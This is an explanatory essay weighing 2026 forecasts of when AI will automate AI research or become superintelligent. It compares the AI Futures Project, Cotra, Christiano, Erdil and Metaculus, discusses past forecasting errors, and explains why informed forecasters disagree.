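They made the new forecasts in several ways. One extends the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Another extends the productivity gains that AI company employees report and gives mid-2028. A third uses their existing model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions, and keeps only those in which AI's contribution reaches a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date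 in those futures is February 2027.

The February date is the least dependable of these, because a model that gave the observed acceleration such a small chance may simply be wrong. Suppose the forecasters had been 90% confident in the model, and that a rival model would have given the observation a 20% chance instead of 4%. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 64%

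They themselves looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusions. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem but rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic. If Ord's lower estimate of the acceleration is right, the case for moving the dates is much weaker.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She does not present this conditional estimate as her median forecast. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

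Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if nobody slows down. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), one of his reasons is that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning research advanced as quickly.

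Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but notes that it also attracts far more investment. The dependence on computing power is still a serious difference, so October's results in mathematics are better evidence that AI can find ideas than that AI research will speed up as much as mathematics.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more cautious. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They say some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete AI research projects that take people months. They think the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They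 describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and say they lack data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

Ege Erdil, a more skeptical researcher, debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly on the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%, a difference both thought fairly small. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so comparing only medians makes the two seem further apart than they are. His 20% before 2029 is about what the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert implies for 2039.

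The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, is later than most of these individuals' forecasts. In late July 2026, the median among about 1,900 people was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test with expert questioners and assemble a complicated model car. The median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which requires an easier conversation test and success at an old video game. Neither set of tests requires AI to do a person's job.

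| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Automated researchers preferable to the best people without AI | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November | AI much better than people at almost everything | about 1/3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | November | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
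| Erdil | November | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | 2040 |
| Chan and colleagues | September | AI completes months-long AI research projects | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July | One system passes a fixed set of tests | October 2032 |
| Kwa at METR | February | AI does 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |

The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If a pause caused them to miss, that would not show they were wrong about the technology.

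### Forecasts that were too slow

AI has often improved faster on tests and in AI research than forecasters expected. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By early March Cotra had withdrawn her forecast and guessed over 100 hours instead (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

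Her correction may have gone too far. METR's lower bound for the horizon in May was 16 hours. From there, the horizon would reach about 60 hours by the end of December if it doubled every four months, or about 35 hours if it doubled every seven. Both figures are above her January median and below her March guess.

Cotra's forecast for AI research changed less. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without any people by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. She still thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI remained worse than people at research judgement and creativity.

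The AI Futures Project and Ryan Greenblatt both underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026, if METR's estimate is correct. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These errors are more relevant to whether AI will soon replace human intelligence than errors in forecasting benchmark scores.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Predictions about whole occupations have a worse record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 computers still couldn't beat the world chess champion. Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was also much too early.

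Simon's error is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers general ability from early success at a few formal problems. It is less useful for judging forecasts made in 2026, because Simon had no measured trend across thousands of tasks and no system that could do ordinary office work. But forecasters still have to extrapolate from the tasks AI has done to all the tasks people do, as Simon did.

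Forecasts with detailed numbers can also overestimate the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

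At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In November, the same group said that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true if capability measures lag but AI helps researchers more than expected at each level of capability. The group now gives more weight to the November finding, though it rests on one estimate for one company.

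### Dates that move back and forth

The AI Futures Project's own dates have shifted in both directions. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues give Kokotajlo's April 2026 dates, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's.

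| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The later rows are forecasts of a harder milestone than the earlier ones, because a superhuman researcher has to do more than write code. If such a researcher arrives in 2027, automated coding presumably does too, which returns the group's forecast to the year in its original scenario.

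Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, and the group explains its changes publicly, so its mistakes are easier to find than those of people who never give a date. But a median that moves by several years within twelve months is not precise to the nearest year. The November forecast will probably move again, possibly to a later date.

The end of 2027 will partly test these forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, and another gives 20%. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should trust the first three times as much as the second if it arrives. If it doesn't, they should trust the second twice as much as the first, because the second gave that outcome an 80% chance and the first only 40%. If none arrives by then, that would be evidence against the early forecasts, but it wouldn't refute them.

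### Why informed people disagree

Some apparent disagreements about timelines would disappear if people said which event they were predicting. Zvi lists several events that "timelines" can refer to, including the arrival of a system with given abilities, its first effects on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. Someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and the automation of the last occupation in 2060 without contradiction, if they thought some jobs would be very hard for machines to learn. Zvi instead expects such a researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do nearly everything, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

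People also disagree about how long obstacles last. In 2025, Patel gave only even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He still says that models' weakness at learning limits their usefulness at work, but he changed his forecast because he now expects AI to speed up its own development.

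Secrecy makes such disagreements harder to resolve. Forecasters who rely on METR's redacted report are trusting the judgement of four researchers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thinks the report "is missing too much" and also quotes Cotra calling for far more concrete evidence. Someone who gives the much smaller acceleration at OpenAI as much weight as METR's report should change their forecast dates less than someone who relies mainly on METR.

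The people with the earliest dates also influence each other. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Cotra thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt for their help with her November post. All of them were reacting to the same report. One error in METR's estimate would affect them all, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. This doesn't make them wrong, and people who study the same question seriously tend to know each other.

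Money may influence forecasts too. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will pay more for a company they expect to automate most office work. Mother Jones reports that a researcher who co-wrote METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the investigation and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that staff who receive such an offer must withdraw. Financial interests can also favour later dates, since researchers raising money for alternatives to language models benefit if investors believe language models will fall short. Christiano's case is harder to explain by money, because he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms.

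Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts recruits people who publish at conferences and in journals, and says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. These researchers have seen the strongest models, so including too few of them may make the median forecast too late. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job building it, so a survey of company staff could be biased towards early dates even if nobody had a financial motive. Only about one in ten of those AI Impacts invited replied, and their views may differ from those of the people who didn't.
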